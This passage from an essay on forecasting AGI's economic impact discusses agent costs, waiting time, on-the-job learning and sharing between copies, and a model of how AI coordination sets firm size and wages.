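On both benchmarks, the better model scored 0.018 higher and cost five to seven times as much. A forecaster who extrapolates only from the best scores is tracking the more expensive systems, which most firms may have little reason to buy.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised this problem for METR's time horizons in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He calculated an agent's hourly cost by dividing what it costs on a task by the hours a person would need. He found moderate evidence that this hourly cost was rising exponentially for the leading agents. If so, the growth in time horizons exaggerates how fast AI is becoming a cheaper alternative to people. But capping an agent's budget at 1/32 of the human cost barely slows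 the growth in horizons, which still double about every three months. This suggests that leading agents are more like system B than system A, at least on software tasks.

The AI company's bill may be only a small part of the cost of using an agent. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) also counts the time users spend waiting for the agent to finish, valued at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour. Waiting made up about 58 to 98 percent of the combined cost. Users who do something else in the meantime avoid much of the waiting cost, but a slow agent is still worth less than a fast one with the same benchmark score and price.

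Some forms of AI cost very little to run. For the image-classifying networks that *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) examines, running the network is a relatively small part of the total cost, even assuming that the worker it replaces makes a decision every second. Large firms have the most reason to adopt a system when most of the cost is in building it, because they can spread that cost over many tasks. A small firm with a few valuable tasks may adopt just as early if most of the cost is in running the system.

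### Learning on the job

Employees are often worth more after a year because they remember corrections and improve, whereas a language model starts each session with the same parameters. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that he thinks this inability to improve on the job is a huge obstacle to AI's economic use. After spending over 100 hours building language-model tools to help produce his podcast, he concluded that large companies have failed to transform their work with AI because it is hard to get human-like labor out of the models, not because managers are old-fashioned. He compares the problem to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student.

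*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* adds that AI companies are paying for elaborate exercises in which models practice using a web browser or Excel. It argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is not imminent. But the practice could be worthwhile in either case, because millions of people use Excel and a company would only have to pay to train one model to use it, which it could then copy.

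Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is less skeptical about the pace of progress. In his experience, once the technology is ready and he has worked out how to make AI do something, the problem stays solved. This is a good reply for repetitive work, but a weaker one for jobs where customers and their problems keep changing.

Hanson had already considered a similar trade-off. He expects ems to do most of their work through "spurs", copies made at the start of the workday that end or retire by its close. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but what they learn from the task is lost. When a reader of Caplan's review suggested switching off an em chef after it wrote a recipe, Hanson replied that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. A chatbot session is much like a spur and has the same drawback.

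If AI learns on the job, its economic effects will depend on whether copies can share what they learn. Suppose 1,000 copies of a system each handle ten unusual insurance claims a month. If they pool their lessons, each can draw on 10,000 cases after one month. A person who handled ten a month would see only 4,800 in a 40-year career. Ems (emulations of human brains) could not easily pool their lessons, because nobody would understand brains well enough to merge their memories.

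Patel thinks that this kind of pooling could make AI superintelligent in practice even without better algorithms, but he expects the ability to arrive gradually. In June 2025 he guessed that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032. In a later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that human-level learning might take another five to ten years, and that the first company to make progress on it probably wouldn't gain a runaway lead.

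An economist needs to know how quickly a system learns and whether what one copy learns reaches the others, but she can ignore whether the system learns by changing its parameters or by keeping notes.

### One system or many

Copies may also have to work together. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind argue that economic change depends on how well AI agents coordinate as well as on their individual skills. Their full paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), gives an example in which each worker in a firm of m workers produces

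L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

L is the firm's competence at its tasks, c is its workers' average ability to coordinate, and φ is 1.75. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last factor is the net loss from having more colleagues to coordinate with, and it disappears when c reaches 1. Output per worker is highest when the firm has φ/(1 − c) − 1 workers:

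| Coordination (c) | Best size of firm |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (coders and writers in the example) | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

How competent an AI is does not affect the best size for a firm of AI workers. An AI that became ten times better at both coding and writing would make these firms ten times as productive, but no larger. Even an AI with modest skills would let one firm supply almost all of a large market if its c were above 1.

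AI's effects on workers also depend on which of its abilities improves. The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, with wages in units of the cost of running one AI copy. When AI is about as good as the average person, nobody loses a job, but competition from AI lowers prices, and wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 for coders and writers and from 2.41 to 1.30 for coordinators. If AI then becomes better than everyone at coding and writing, coordinators earn more than coders and writers (0.48 against 0.39) because they make the AI copies more productive. If AI passes the coordination threshold instead, some coordinators lose their jobs, while all the coders and writers keep theirs.

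The speed of the change can also depend on which capability improves. In a version where people can earn more outside these firms, better task skills gradually reduce the number of specialists in a mixed firm from 4.58 to zero. Better coordination doesn't affect their employment until c reaches about 0.85, when firms made up only of AI become cheaper and all 12 specialists lose their jobs at once.

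Imas and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration and stress that these results are not forecasts. Present systems seem to be well below the threshold. The paper cites tests in which teams of language-model agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and an estimate by Noam Brown of OpenAI that coordination among agents accounts for less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs. In a note about the project, Imas writes that most benchmarks don't yet measure coordination, and that AI's impact will probably show up in wages before it shows up in employment or market structure.

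The model treats coordination as a capability, but the reasons to think AI could pass the threshold depend on its form. Copies of one model have the same parameters, can hand over all their work in progress and can pursue the same objective. A patchwork of agents from rival companies would have fewer of these advantages. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive as a society of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any one model. Variety can help such a group. In the example, a coder or a writer working alone has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each has 5, because each makes up for the other's weakness. Specialized AIs could gain in the same way, while copies of one model all share its weaknesses.

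*Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* argues that economics relies on agents who can't share their internal states and therefore have to negotiate. If AI systems could merge and separate at will, it would be hard to say how many workers a firm had or what each one earned. A forecaster could still measure the firm's output and the compute it used, but models based on individual wages would be much less useful.

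### What a forecaster needs to know about form

For a forecast of next year, an economist can mostly test the available systems and look up their prices. For 2040 she can't, so she needs to make some assumptions about form:

- how much of the cost comes from building the system and how much from running it, and how fast each is falling
- whether more chips can make it work faster
- whether it learns from its work, and whether copies can share the lessons
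- how well many copies, or many different systems, can work together
- how much human checking it needs

The architecture of an AGI system affects the economy only through what the system can do and what it costs to use. These properties are much less detailed than a design, so they should be easier to forecast. A forecaster who has estimates of them can leave out whether the system is a transformer, a state-space model or something nobody has thought of yet. If a replacement for attention made long tasks ten times cheaper, that would be very important, but the forecaster could represent it by dividing a price by ten.
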